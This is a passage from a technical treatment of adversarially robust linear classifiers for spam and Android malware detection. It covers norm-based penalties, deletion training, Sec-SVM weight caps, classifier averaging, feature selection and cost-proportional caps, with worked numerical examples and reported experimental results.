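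The coefficient $n\varepsilon$ is also much larger than the values normally used. To cover one word change in each of 500 messages, an infinity-norm SVM needs a $T$ of 500, or a $C$ of 0.002. The $C$ of 0.1 from the earlier example covers only ten changes in total, or one fiftieth of a word per message. A defender can therefore use the theorem to choose which norm to penalise, but can't use its budget to predict how many edits per message the classifier will withstand. Adding the term $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ only to the losses of spam messages reduces the coefficient somewhat, and is reasonable because spammers have no reason to edit legitimate mail.

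Xu and colleagues considered the per-example budgets in earlier work overly conservative, because replacing their own shared budget with the smallest set of separate budgets that contains it would allow $n$ times as much total disturbance. The objection is fair for measurement noise, which rarely pushes every example in its worst direction at once. But spammers do push every message in its worst direction, so per-example budgets are the realistic choice for spam.

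The two are easy to confuse. In *Gaussian Robust Classification*, Ginodi (2010) summarises the theorem as letting an adversary move each point within a ball of fixed radius, but the formula later in his thesis has the shared budget.

A stricter approach is to demand that every training example survive its own attacker. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) studies an SVM of this kind for an ℓ∞ attacker. It keeps the standard ℓ2 penalty but requires each example to have a margin of at least 1 after the worst move, which shifts every feature by the full budget against the sign of its weight. For a sparse attacker, the corresponding requirement would be

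$$y_i f(x_i) \ge 1+\varepsilon\|w\|_\infty \quad\text{for every } i.$$

Weights can satisfy this only if some classifier puts every training example on the correct side of the boundary and more than $\varepsilon$ away from it in the ℓ1 norm. This version therefore requires separable data, whereas the equivalence with a regularised SVM holds only for non-separable data.

### What low training loss leaves open

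The theorem and the upper bound both concern the training examples. New spam can score lower than any of them, for instance because the spammer is selling something no training message mentioned.

Xu and colleagues used robustness to prove a result about new data, but only for unedited data. They treat a set of new examples as a disturbed copy of the training set, pairing each new example, where possible, with a training example that has the same label and lies within a Euclidean distance $\delta$. As both sets grow, the share of unpaired examples shrinks to zero. The expected error on new data is then at most the average hinge loss in training, plus $\delta\|w\|_2$, plus a term that vanishes as the training set grows.

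That last term can take a very large number of examples to vanish, because the proof divides the space of inputs into small cells and requires enough examples to fill them evenly. Ten features between 0 and 1 with a $\delta$ of 1 give about two million cells. The theorem explains why regularised SVMs learn well from unmanipulated data given enough examples, but it gives no useful figure for a spam filter that uses thousands of words as features, and it doesn't cover a spammer who edits the new messages.

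### Training against deleted words

Norms treat all messages alike. Globerson and Roweis trained against an attacker who deletes $K$ features, and the damage then depends on which features each example contains. Write $x_{ij}$ for feature $j$ of example $i$, and $s_i$ for the sum of the $K$ largest values of $y_i w_j x_{ij}$. The worst-case hinge loss is

$$\max(0,\ 1-y_i f(x_i)+s_i).$$

In the uneven filter, the four words in the example spam message contribute 1.2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. With $K=2$, the attacker deletes "pills" and "winner". This lowers the score by 1.7, from 1.8 to 0.1, and leaves a hinge loss of 0.9.

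Training has to minimise a loss that contains this maximum over deletions, and the number of possible deletions is enormous. Globerson and Roweis got around this by first allowing the attacker to delete fractions of features. This doesn't help the attacker, because deleting the $K$ strongest features completely is still the best choice. They could then use linear programming duality to rewrite the maximum as a minimum:

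$$s_i = \min_{z,\,v}\ Kz + \sum_j v_j \quad\text{with}\quad v_j\ge 0,\quad z+v_j\ge y_i w_j x_{ij}.$$

For a given $z$, the best $v_j$ is the amount by which feature $j$'s contribution exceeds $z$, or zero if it doesn't. In the example, $z=0.5$ gives 2 × 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.7, the correct answer. Setting $z$ to 1 gives 2.2, setting it to 0.1 gives 1.8, and no value gives less than 1.7. A training program can choose $z$ and $v$ together with the weights, in one convex problem that standard software can solve.

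The robust training problem has roughly $n \times d$ variables, compared with $n + d$ for an ordinary SVM. Globerson and Roweis considered it feasible for about a thousand examples with a thousand features. A thousand Android apps with 10,000 strings each would require about ten million variables.

They also looked at an attacker who has to delete the same features from every example, as when a camera has dead pixels. This attacker is weaker, but training against it is harder because the choice of features affects the loss on every example. The only practical method they found was to try every combination of features, which works only when there are few combinations.

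In their spam experiments, Globerson and Roweis trained on just 50 messages and then deleted words from the test messages. On a public collection with 57 terms, their method made fewer errors than a standard SVM even before any deletions. On one author's mail, with 185 terms, it was better for up to 20 deletions, after which both methods did no better than always guessing the more common class. The deletions were random, and Globerson and Roweis chose $K$ using other messages with the same number of deletions. The experiments show that the method can handle missing words, but they did not test it against a spammer who knows the weights.

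Deletion training can also leave a dangerous weight in place. In the uneven filter, a legitimate message that contains "meeting", "attached", "thanks" and "Tuesday" scores −3.7. Deleting "meeting" raises the score to −1.2, which still gives no hinge loss. The example spam message doesn't contain "meeting", so the word's weight doesn't affect its score. The weight of −2.5 therefore causes no hinge loss on either message in training with $K=1$, even though a spammer can get past the filter with one edit by adding "meeting".

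### Deletion training with a cap

Dekel, Shamir and Xiao (2009), in *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features*, trained against deletions and also set a hard limit on the size of each weight, $\|w\|_\infty \le c$. They chose this limit over the squared ℓ2 penalty that Globerson and Roweis used because an ℓ2 penalty can still leave most of the weight on one very informative feature.

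Features can also differ in importance. The designer gives each feature a value, and the attacker may delete any set of features whose values add up to at most a fixed budget. The required margin increases with the total value of the remaining features. With 100 features of equal value and a budget of 20 deletions, training aims for a margin of 1 after all 20 deletions and 1.25 with none.

Written out in full, this gives each training example a separate constraint for every set of features the attacker could delete. For 20 deletions out of 100 features, that is more than $10^{20}$ constraints per example. Dekel and colleagues replaced them with a much smaller linear programme, using the same kind of duality as Globerson and Roweis. The small version is exact if every feature is 0 or 1 and the budget is a whole number. For other feature values, if the inputs are of limited size, its optimal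 average loss exceeds that of the full version by at most $c$.

Solving the linear programme takes time proportional to the number of examples and to the square of the number of features. For larger problems, they proposed a modified perceptron, an old algorithm that goes through the examples one at a time and adjusts the weights when an example produces a loss. After each adjustment, their version resets any weight beyond the cap to the cap. They found it faster than the linear programme but apparently slightly less accurate.

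Dekel and colleagues also proved a bound on the classifier's error on new messages from which an attacker has deleted features, and Xu and colleagues' results do not include such a bound. The bound holds if the messages, before the attacker alters them, come from the same source as the training data. It depends directly on the cap, because a smaller cap allows fewer possible classifiers and so makes fitting chance patterns less likely.

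But the bound requires a lot of data. Suppose there are 1,000 yes/no features of equal value, a cap of 0.1 and an attacker who can delete 50 of the features. Even if every training example keeps the required margin, the simpler version of the bound needs about 120,000 training examples to guarantee an error rate below 10% with 95% confidence.

A cap also helps when features take on random values. If an attacker chooses $N$ features but can only replace them with random noise between −1 and 1 that averages zero, the positive and negative errors partly cancel, which they would not if the attacker also chose the new values. With a cap of $c$, a margin of $c\sqrt{2N\ln(1/p)}$ on the other features keeps the probability of a mistake at $p$ or below. For 20 corrupted features and a probability of 1%, this margin is about 1.4 with a cap of 0.1 and 6.8 with a cap of 0.5.

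### Between the largest weight and the sum

An attacker who flips $K$ yes/no features can lower a score by at most the sum of the $K$ largest absolute weights. Write this sum as

$$\|w\|_{(K)} = |w_{(1)}|+\dots+|w_{(K)}|.$$

The top-$K$ sum, which adds the $K$ largest absolute values of the weights, is a norm. Multiplying the weights by $c$ multiplies the sum by $|c|$, and the sum is zero only if all the weights are zero. It also satisfies the triangle inequality. Suppose $w = u+v$, and take the $K$ features where $|w|$ is largest. On those features, the absolute values of $u$ add up to at most the top-$K$ sum of $u$, and the same is true of $v$. The top-$K$ sum of $w$ is therefore at most the top-$K$ sums of $u$ and $v$ together.

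The top-$K$ norm equals the ℓ∞ norm at $K=1$ and the ℓ1 norm at $K=d$. For values of $K$ in between, it is at most $K\|w\|_\infty$, the penalty for an attacker with an ℓ1 budget of $K$. The table compares the top-$K$ norm with $K\|w\|_\infty$ for the invented filters.

| K | Top-K norm, uneven filter | K × largest weight, uneven filter | Either measure, even filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
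| 2 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 5.5 | 20.0 | 4.0 |

The gap arises because an attacker with an ℓ1 budget of 4 can change one feature by 4, while four flips must change four different features. Penalising the largest weight is therefore exact for the ℓ1 budget but only an upper bound for flips. The top-$K$ norm is exact for an attacker who can change each feature by at most 1, in either direction, and all features by at most $K$ in total. Even the top-$K$ norm overstates what some spammers can do, because it does not depend on which words the message already contains.

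An attacker who flips four features can do as much damage to a classifier with one weight of 2 as to one with four weights of 0.5, because both have a top-4 norm of 2. Four times the largest weight, however, is 8 for the first classifier and 2 for the second. A defender who is sure that attackers will flip exactly four features has no reason to prefer the even weights, but if an attacker flips only one, the even weights reduce the possible damage by a factor of four. A single cap on the largest weight limits the damage from any number of flips.

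The top-$K$ norm also takes little computation to use in training. *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2008) surveys problems in which at most a given number of coefficients can deviate from their expected values. Duality turns such problems into ordinary linear programmes, the same step Globerson and Roweis used for deletions. For the top-$K$ norm, this step adds only about $d$ variables instead of $nd$, because the norm depends on the weights and not on the individual messages.

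According to the survey, if 100 coefficients vary independently and symmetrically around their expected values, protecting a constraint against the worst 30 deviations keeps it satisfied with a probability of about 99%, even when all 100 vary. This works only because random deviations tend to cancel out. It doesn't justify choosing a small $K$ against an attacker, since an attacker who can make 100 edits will choose them all to lower the score.

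### Adding two penalties

Demontis and colleagues proposed an "octagonal" penalty, which is a weighted sum of two norms, $(1-\rho)\|w\|_1 + \rho\|w\|_\infty$, with $\rho$ between 0 and 1. They added the ℓ1 term because it sets more weights to zero, which saves memory and processing time on small devices. In robust SVM training, the same penalty also corresponds to a particular set of changes that an attacker can make to the input.

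Suppose the attacker can make a change $u$ that moves every feature by up to $\varepsilon_1$, and on top of it a change $v$ with an ℓ1 norm of up to $\varepsilon_2$. Because the score is linear, the two changes don't interfere with each other, and the attacker can make the worst possible choice of each. Together they can lower the margin by

$$\varepsilon_1\|w\|_1+\varepsilon_2\|w\|_\infty.$$

Adding two norm penalties thus means training against an attacker who can use both budgets in full. The combined set of moves is still bounded and symmetric, so Xu and colleagues' theorem applies to it. With $\rho = 0.8$ and $C = 0.1$, for example, the octagonal SVM corresponds to a shared ℓ∞ budget of 2 and a shared ℓ1 budget of 8.

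The top-$K$ norm also combines these two measures, but its attacker makes a single change that must stay within both limits, at most 1 per feature and at most $K$ in total. Each extra limit weakens this attacker, unlike the octagonal attacker's extra budgets, which make it stronger.

### Current work on robust training

Researchers now usually call this adversarial training, and the linear case is well understood. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) describes five years of extensive research on it. The paper's own method is closer to the per-example loss than to a regularised SVM, because the attacker's permitted changes shape the loss and the penalty together instead of adding a separate penalty.

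*Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (2026) also applies a shared budget, but to models that predict a number. As in an SVM, the loss on each example, here the squared error, grows with the dual norm of the weights. Under the budgets in that analysis, however, further changes to the same example bring diminishing returns, so the attacker does more damage by spreading the changes over many examples. With the hinge loss, the attacker can do the maximum damage by using the whole budget on one example that the classifier already gets wrong.

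Nonlinear SVMs are harder to protect because their weights apply to transformed features, while an attacker edits the original input. The worst edit therefore no longer has a simple formula. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) calls adversarial training of these classifiers an open problem. Earlier methods applied Xu and colleagues' bound to the transformed features, which the paper says is often too conservative. It proposes minimising an upper bound on the loss after changes to the original input.

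A classifier that can take any shape may have no list of weights to penalise. *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (2026) builds on an earlier finding that adversarial training for two classes is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on a measure of the decision boundary's length.

Other researchers are trying to rule out impossible attacks. A norm limit can include changes that no attacker could make, such as lowering a word count below zero, and training against them lowers accuracy unnecessarily. Tanaka, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An uncertainty model for positive-valued parameters with application to robust optimization*, address a similar problem for quantities that are always positive. They measure a change by the ratio $t$ of the new value to the old one and limit $t - \ln t - 1$, which is zero when nothing changes and grows without bound as the new value approaches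 zero. Any finite limit therefore keeps every value above zero. They tested the method on SVMs and on planning for solar power and batteries. The method would not apply directly to word counts, because most of them are already zero.

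## Training a classifier with limited weights

Against a sparse attacker, a defender wants the largest weight to be small, and the simplest way to ensure this is to forbid large weights outright. Sec-SVM, which Demontis and colleagues introduced in the Android study, keeps the SVM's squared penalty and hinge loss but gives every weight a lower limit $l_j$ and an upper limit $u_j$:

$$\min_{w,b}\ \frac{1}{2}\sum_j w_j^2 + C\sum_i \max(0,\ 1-y_i f(x_i)) \quad\text{subject to}\quad l_j \le w_j \le u_j.$$

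Setting every $u_j$ to $c$ and every $l_j$ to $-c$ caps the absolute value of every weight at $c$. The constant $b$ is not limited. Demontis and colleagues chose limits over a penalty on the largest weight because limits let a designer treat some features differently from others. The limits would also work with other loss functions, such as that of logistic regression.

The limits keep the problem convex, so training can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. The squared penalty ensures that exactly one set of weights is optimal. Two training runs that start from different weights should therefore end with nearly the same ones, so the designer can easily check the training by comparing the results.

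### Sec-SVM step by step

The training algorithm is a form of stochastic gradient descent, which improves the weights in many small steps, each using only part of the training data.

1. Start with random weights within the limits, and calculate the objective.
2. Pick a random subset of the training examples and find those with a margin below 1. The others have no hinge loss, so they have no effect on this step.
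3. Calculate the gradient, which for the weights is $w - C\sum y_i x_i$ and for the constant is $-C\sum y_i$. Both sums run over the examples found in step 2.
4. Subtract the gradient, multiplied by a step size, from the weights.
5. Replace any weight that is now outside its limits with the nearest limit.
6. Update $b$ in the same way as the weights, but without limits.
7. Recalculate the objective. If it has changed by less than a small tolerance, stop. Otherwise return to step 2.

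For example, a filter might use three words, with a cap of 0.5, a $C$ of 1 and current weights of (−0.2, 0.4, 0.4). Among the messages with margins below 1, the first word appears in three more spam messages than legitimate ones, the second in one more legitimate message than spam, and the third in one more spam message than legitimate. The gradient is then (−3.2, 1.4, −0.6). A step size of 0.5 moves the weights to (1.4, −0.3, 0.7), and step 5 applies the cap, giving (0.5, −0.3, 0.5).

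Step 5 is a projection, meaning that it moves the weights to the nearest point that satisfies the limits. Finding that point can be hard in general, but here each limit applies to a single weight, so the program only has to compare each weight with its two limits.

Demontis and colleagues halved the step size every 100 steps and at each step used the best of several multiples of it. With their 30,000 training apps, the first steps had sizes between about 0.03 and 0.2. After 1,000 steps, the size has fallen by a factor of about 1,000. Steps this small barely change the objective, so the stopping rule can end training while the weights are still far from the best ones.

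The published gradient formula also sums over the examples in the subset without scaling the sum up to the whole training set. If the subset contains a tenth of the data, the hinge loss influences the weights only a tenth as much on average, as if $C$ were ten times smaller. Anyone who changes the subset size should also adjust $C$.

The Python library SecML includes a version of Sec-SVM that defaults to a step size of 0.5, a tolerance of 0.0001, a maximum of 10,000 steps and infinite weight limits. A user who doesn't set the limits therefore trains an ordinary SVM.

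### Why clipping afterwards gives a different filter

Clipping the large weights of an ordinary SVM after training reduces the influence of the strong words without increasing the weights of the weak ones. For example, limiting the uneven spam filter's weights to between −0.5 and 0.5 changes "pills" from 1.2 to 0.5, "meeting" from −2.5 to −0.5 and "attached" from −0.6 to −0.5, and leaves the other five words unchanged. The example spam message's score drops from 1.8 to 1.1, and three edits get it past the filter, compared with four for the even filter, whose largest weight is also 0.5.

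Training under the cap limits large weights and lets smaller ones rise to compensate. Suppose a spam message contains only "pills" and "free", and a filter gives these words weights of 1.2 and 0.2, with a bias of −0.2. The message scores 1.2 and has no hinge loss. Clipping the weights at 0.5 lowers the score to 0.5 and raises the loss to 0.5. If training continues, the next gradient step raises both weights. The projection returns "pills" to 0.5, but "free" can keep rising. Once it reaches 0.5, the message scores 0.8 and its loss falls to 0.2. Over thousands of such messages, training gradually moves weight onto words that an ordinary SVM would have neglected. The modified perceptron of Dekel and colleagues has the same advantage.

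### Penalising the largest weight

In the infinity-norm SVM from the paper on sparsity, training itself decides how large the largest weight should be. Demontis and colleagues point out that this training is a linear programme, a problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear. Write $t$ for the largest absolute weight and $\xi_i$ for the hinge loss of example $i$. The programme is

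$$\min_{w,b,t,\xi}\ t + C\sum_i \xi_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad -t\le w_j\le t,\quad y_i f(x_i)\ge 1-\xi_i,\quad \xi_i\ge 0.$$

The spam experiment used 200 words and 500 training emails, so the training problem had 702 variables. Standard software solves a problem of this size easily and needs no step size or stopping rule. For large collections, the small steps of Sec-SVM are more practical.

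The two methods also treat rare words differently. In the infinity-norm SVM, raising a weight adds no penalty until it reaches $t$, so a word that occurs in a single training message can receive the full weight if that lowers the message's loss. Sec-SVM keeps the squared penalty, which limits the weight of such a word to at most $C$. With a $C$ of 0.1 and a cap of 0.5, a word must appear in at least five training messages to reach the cap. The infinity-norm SVM's only comparable protection against chance patterns is a lower $C$ for the whole classifier.

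The octagonal penalty, $(1-\rho)\|w\|_1+\rho\|w\|_\infty$, penalises every nonzero weight. Its name comes from the case of two features, where the pairs of weights with the same penalty form an octagon. With $\rho = 0.8$, raising the largest weight by one unit adds 1 to the penalty, and raising a smaller one adds 0.2. A weight therefore stays at exactly zero if raising it would reduce the loss term by less than 0.2 per unit. Lowering $\rho$ removes more features, but it also reduces the extra penalty on a single dominant weight. Training remains a linear programme, with one additional variable for the absolute value of each weight.

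To choose $C$ and $\rho$, Demontis and colleagues maximised

$$\text{AUC} + \alpha E + \beta S,$$

where $S$ is the share of weights that equal zero and $E$ is the evenness. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a random malicious input scores higher than a random harmless one. They set $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0.1, except for spam, where they raised $\alpha$ to 0.2. A gain of 0.1 in evenness could then make up for a loss of 0.02 in AUC. The two rewards partly conflict, because a weight of zero adds to $S$ but lowers the average absolute weight and therefore $E$.

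### Averaging many classifiers

Kolcz and Teo proposed several ways of evening out weights, including one that needs no new training algorithm. The designer trains many ordinary linear classifiers, each on a random subset of the features, and averages their weights, using a weight of zero for any feature a classifier didn't see. The average is also a linear classifier, so it runs as fast as a single one.

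Suppose each classifier sees a random half of the features. A strong word gets a weight of 2.5 whenever it is available. A weaker word gets 0.2 alongside the strong one and 1.0 without it. The strong word is missing from half the classifiers, so its average weight is 1.25. The weaker word is also missing from half, but it has a weight of 0.2 in a quarter of them and 1.0 in another quarter, so its average is 0.3. The strong word's weight is 12.5 times the weaker word's in a single classifier with both words, but only about four times after averaging.

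In *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010) recognised this as the random subspace method, which other researchers already used to improve accuracy. They compared it with bagging, which gives each classifier a random sample of the training examples instead of the features. One of their two filters used 20,000 words as yes/no features. The other set the weights for SpamAssassin, a widely used spam filter that adds up the results of several hundred tests. Of these tests, 549 were relevant to their emails.

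The table shows their results for SVMs that are not under attack. The detection rate is an average over false-alarm rates from 0 to 10%. Evenness is the older measure, based on the shares of the top features. Each average combines 20 classifiers.

| Method | Words: detection | Words: evenness | SpamAssassin: detection | SpamAssassin: evenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single SVM | 99.3% | 0.233 | 98.3% | 0.147 |
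| Average, 30% of examples each | 99.7% | 0.274 | 98.4% | 0.143 |
| Average, 50% of features each | 99.3% | 0.248 | 97.3% | 0.365 |
| Average, 30% of features each | 99.2% | 0.251 | 96.8% | 0.434 |
| SpamAssassin's own weights | – | – | 97.4% | 0.601 |

In the word filter, many words carry useful information, and averaging changed little. In SpamAssassin, nine tests based on a built-in text classifier are far more informative than the rest. When each SVM was trained on only 30% of the tests, many had few or none of the nine and had to rely on the others. The evenness of the weights roughly tripled, but the share of missed spam rose from 1.7% to 3.2%. Sampling the examples did not even out the weights, because every SVM still used all nine tests.

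SpamAssassin's developers adjusted its learned weights by hand because they didn't consider them reliable enough. The adjusted weights were more even than any the algorithms produced, and the filter detected about as much spam with them as the 50% average did. These experienced engineers had thus accepted a loss of accuracy similar to the one that random subsets caused.

To build the averaged classifier in the Android study, Demontis and colleagues trained each SVM on 80% of the examples and 50% of the features. Without attacks, the averaged classifier detected over 96% of malware at a 1% false-alarm rate, slightly more than the ordinary SVM or Sec-SVM. Averaging suits a defender who can't give up any accuracy on ordinary inputs, but it doesn't guarantee any particular limit on the weights, and the designer learns the largest weight only after training.

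### Choosing the cap

Ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to the right cap, because looser limits usually fit unmanipulated data at least as well. For Sec-SVM, Demontis and colleagues therefore scored each candidate by

$$A + \lambda\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} A_m.$$

Here $A$ is the detection rate without attack, and $A_m$ is the rate after a simulated attacker makes up to $m$ edits to each malicious app. The attacker knows the weights and makes the best edits, whether additions or removals. Averaging over attack sizes avoids choosing a cap that works well against exactly ten edits but poorly against five.

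All detection rates are for a false-alarm rate of 1%. Comparing detectors at different false-alarm rates would be unfair, because a detector that flags more apps of every kind is also harder to evade.

The search covered nine pairs of limits, combining upper limits of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 with lower limits of −1, −0.5 and −0.1. Each pair applied to all features. Fivefold cross-validation trains on four fifths of the data and tests on the remaining fifth, repeating this for each fifth, so the search required 45 training runs. Simulating the attacks required no further training. $C$ was 1 throughout, because changing it had made little difference to accuracy except at high values, where the SVMs overfitted.

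The published value of $\lambda$ is 0.01, chosen to avoid sacrificing ordinary detection unnecessarily. It is so small that security affects the choice only between caps that perform almost equally well on ordinary apps. Suppose a classifier with one cap detects 95.0% of malware without attack and an average of 40% under attack, while with another cap it detects 94.6% and 75%. The scores are 0.9540 and 0.9535, so the first cap is chosen. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the scores would be 0.990 and 1.021, and the second would be chosen.

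The maximum attack size $M$ also affects the choice of candidate. If no candidate detects anything after 50 edits, raising $M$ from 50 to 500 makes the differences between the attack averages ten times smaller, which has the same effect as dividing $\lambda$ by ten.

Zhang and colleagues used a similar score to select features, but chose $\lambda$ by a clearer rule. They decided in advance to accept a loss of at most one percentage point of detection without attack, and took the largest $\lambda$ that met this condition, which was 0.5 among the candidates 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. If $\lambda$ was too large, the filter generalised poorly and detection was low both with and without attack. If it was too small, detection could fall quickly as the number of edits increased. A defender can choose a cap by the same rule, taking the one with the best detection under attack among those that reduce ordinary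 accuracy by no more than an agreed amount.

Measuring how even the weights are is quicker than simulating attacks, but the evidence that evenness indicates robustness is mixed. Biggio and colleagues found that the two mostly rose and fell together across their averaged classifiers. Zhang and colleagues trained 200 linear classifiers on 200 emails each and found almost no correlation between the older evenness measure and the average number of edits needed to evade them. The results may differ because Biggio and colleagues compared variants of the same filter, trained on the same emails, whereas Zhang and colleagues' classifiers came from different training sets and could also differ in how far their messages were from the boundary. Evenness does not reflect that distance, so simulated attacks are the safer basis for choosing a cap on the weights.

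### Caps that are too loose or too tight

A cap has no effect if it is higher than the largest weight an ordinary SVM would learn. In the Android study, the largest weight averaged 2.5, so a cap of 3 would usually have changed nothing. A cap of 2 would have reduced only the few largest weights.

An extremely tight cap makes the classifier ignore how informative each feature is. Suppose a spam filter has equal numbers of spam and legitimate training messages, and its cap is so low that no message can reach a margin of 1. Every message then has a hinge loss of exactly $1 - y_i f(x_i)$. Let $D_j$ be the number of spam messages that contain word $j$ minus the number of legitimate ones. The part of the objective that depends on $w_j$ is

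$$\frac{1}{2}w_j^2 - C D_j w_j.$$

Without a cap, this would be lowest at $w_j = CD_j$. With a $C$ of 1 and a cap of 0.01, every word with a nonzero $D_j$ ends up at the cap, so the filter becomes a simple vote in which chance differences count as much as real ones. For example, a word that occurs in 500 spam messages and no legitimate ones gets the same weight as one that occurs in 301 spam messages and 300 legitimate ones.

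Unequal class sizes add another problem. Only about 4% of the apps in the Android study were malware, so if the weights are too small to matter, the hinge loss is lowest when $b$ is about −1. With a cap of 0.01, an app would then need more than 100 incriminating strings to score above zero. The designer can correct this by lowering the threshold until the false-alarm rate reaches the desired level, but that doesn't restore the lost information about which strings matter most.

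### The price in accuracy and memory

Between these extremes, the cost in accuracy depends on how many features carry the signal. Suppose a spam message and a legitimate one differ in $k$ yes/no features. Their scores can differ by at most $kc$. Giving both a margin of 1 requires a difference of at least 2, so

$$c \ge \frac{2}{k}.$$

With 20 such features a cap of 0.1 can be enough, but with four it has to be at least 0.5. Under a lower cap, some hinge loss remains even if the classifier gets both messages right. To reduce that loss, training gives weight to weaker features, some of which may have matched the training labels only by chance. A cap should therefore reduce accuracy without attack only slightly in a filter with thousands of useful words, and more in one like SpamAssassin, which relies mostly on nine tests. On the Android data, where thousands of strings were available, Sec-SVM's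 detection rate without attack was only slightly lower than the ordinary SVM's.

Evenly distributed weights also make a classifier dense, meaning that few weights are zero. Storing a four-byte weight for each of Drebin's million or more strings takes at least 4 megabytes. A sparse classifier with 10,000 nonzero weights needs about 80 kilobytes, including the list of corresponding features. This difference matters on a small embedded device but hardly on a current phone. Density has less effect on scoring time, because the classifier adds up only the weights of strings that the app contains. However, the program must look for every string with a nonzero weight.

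Limiting the weights can also make decisions harder to explain. Drebin shows users the strings that contributed most to a decision, but it can't give them a short list if hundreds of strings have the same weight. The octagonal penalty is a compromise for such cases. In the sparsity experiments, it gave much sparser weights than the infinity-norm SVM and still provided reasonable security.

### Removing features makes evasion easier

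A more common way to make a classifier small is to select the most informative features before training and discard the rest. This can make the classifier easier to attack without changing its accuracy on ordinary inputs. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers* (2017) compared spam filters based on SVMs and logistic regression, each using the 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 or 20,000 most informative words. The filters were trained on 10,000 emails and tested on the next 10,000. Without attacks, all eight performed about equally well. Against an attacker who knew the weights, logistic regression with 20,000 words was clearly the best, however many edits the attacker made.

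The extra words add redundancy. If "pills", "pharmacy" and "prescription" tend to occur in the same spam, one of them is enough to recognise it, and a selection method that aims for a small set may drop the other two. The spammer then has to disguise only one word instead of three. More features do not make a filter secure, however, since 30 to 50 edits per message were enough to get all the spam past any of the eight filters in the same experiment.

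Zhang and colleagues asked whether a better selection method could avoid the problem. They first narrowed more than 20,000 words to 500 without a significant loss of accuracy, and trained linear SVMs on 2,500 emails. The ordinary method started with no words and repeatedly added the one that most improved accuracy. Their method instead added the word that most increased the sum of accuracy and $\lambda$ times the average number of edits an attacker would need.

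Without attacks, the two selection methods showed no statistically significant difference in detection at a false-alarm rate of 1%, whether the filters used 100, 200, 300 or 400 words. Against attackers who could edit up to 20 words, the ordinary selection was significantly worse at all four sizes, even if the attacker didn't know the weights and had to practise on a substitute filter trained on 500 emails. With 20 edits, however, such an attacker could get past the filter almost every time, so better selection only increased the number of edits needed.

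Choosing 100 of 500 words with their method means testing 45,050 candidate sets. With fivefold cross-validation, that takes about 225,000 training runs, each followed by simulated attacks. Selection happens only once, before anyone uses the filter, so this much computation may be acceptable for a few hundred features, but it would not be practical for the million strings in Drebin. A defender with that many features can instead discard those that hardly differ between the classes, as Demontis and colleagues did, and rely on the cap to spread the weight over the rest.

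### More training data for stronger attackers

Robustness can also require more training examples. Gourdeau (2023) showed this in the thesis *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* for an attacker who may flip up to $K$ yes/no features of each new input. The number of examples needed to robustly learn even very simple rules, such as "flag the message if it contains all of these words", grows at least in proportion to $2^K$, even if all inputs are equally likely. Going from 10 flips to 20 multiplies this lower bound by 1,024. Linear classifiers can express all of these rules, so the bound applies to learning linear classifiers in general.

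The result uses a strict definition of robustness, in which the classifier has to agree with the true rule on every edited input, even when the edit changes the right answer, for example by removing a required word. In spam filtering, a message that advertises pills is still spam after the spammer adds "meeting", so the filter only has to keep giving the same answer. A defender therefore can't use Gourdeau's bound to work out how many emails it takes to train a capped filter.

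## Setting different limits for features that are easier or harder to change

A single weight limit for all features makes sense if they are all equally hard for an attacker to change, but some are much easier to change than others. In the Android study by Demontis and colleagues, the ordinary SVM gave a large negative weight to a declaration that the app uses a touchscreen. Only 0.6% of malicious apps contained this string, and an attacker can add it to the manifest without affecting how the app runs. Simulated attacks on the SVM changed it more often than most other strings. By contrast, an attacker can't remove the permission to send text messages from an app that makes its money by sending them.

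### Caps in proportion to cost

Write $p_j$ for the price of changing feature $j$ by one unit, whether in money, effort or lost customers, and let the attacker have a budget $B$. The attacker can afford any change $r$ for which the sum of $p_j|r_j|$ is at most $B$. One unit of budget spent on feature $j$ moves the score by at most $|w_j|/p_j$, so

$$|w\cdot r| \;\le\; \sum_j \frac{|w_j|}{p_j}\,p_j|r_j| \;\le\; B\,\max_j\frac{|w_j|}{p_j}.$$

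If the designer wants each unit of budget to buy a score change of at most $\tau$, the limits are

$$|w_j| \le \tau p_j \quad\text{for every } j,$$

and evasion then costs more than $f(x)/\tau$. The caps are proportional to the prices. Tightening the cap on one feature alone would not improve this guarantee, because the attacker could spend the budget on a different feature that is still at its limit. The weighted budget is also a norm, so the theorem of Xu, Caramanis and Mannor applies to it, with the largest $|w_j|/p_j$ as the matching penalty.

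Suppose adding a harmless word to the example spam message costs the spammer 1, while removing a word from the sales pitch costs 5 because fewer people buy. With $\tau = 0.1$, harmless words get a cap of 0.1 and spam words get a cap of 0.5. The table compares the even filter with one that uses these caps.

| | Even filter | Price-based filter |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of each spam word | 0.5 | 0.5 |
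| Weight of each harmless word | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Constant | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Score of the spam message | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Score of a legitimate message with all four harmless words | −2.2 | −1.0 |
| Cheapest evasion | 4 (add four words) | 15 (remove three words) |

Both filters give both messages a margin of at least 1, but evading the price-based filter costs almost four times as much. The drawback is that the price-based filter gives harmless words little weight. A legitimate message that contains "free" and "offer" as well as the four harmless words scores −1.2 in the even filter but exactly 0 in the price-based filter, so the price-based filter flags it.

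When yes/no features take different amounts of effort to change, sorting them by score reduction per unit of effort no longer guarantees the best attack. Suppose a spammer with an effort budget of 5 can lower the score by 0.4 using 1 unit, or by 1.5 using all 5. The first edit lowers the score more per unit, but it leaves too little effort for the second, which lowers the score more overall. Finding the best set of edits is a knapsack problem, which can be slow to solve exactly. The bound still holds, since 5 × 0.4 = 2.0 is more than 1.5, the largest reduction the spammer can achieve.

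### Changing the units changes the cap

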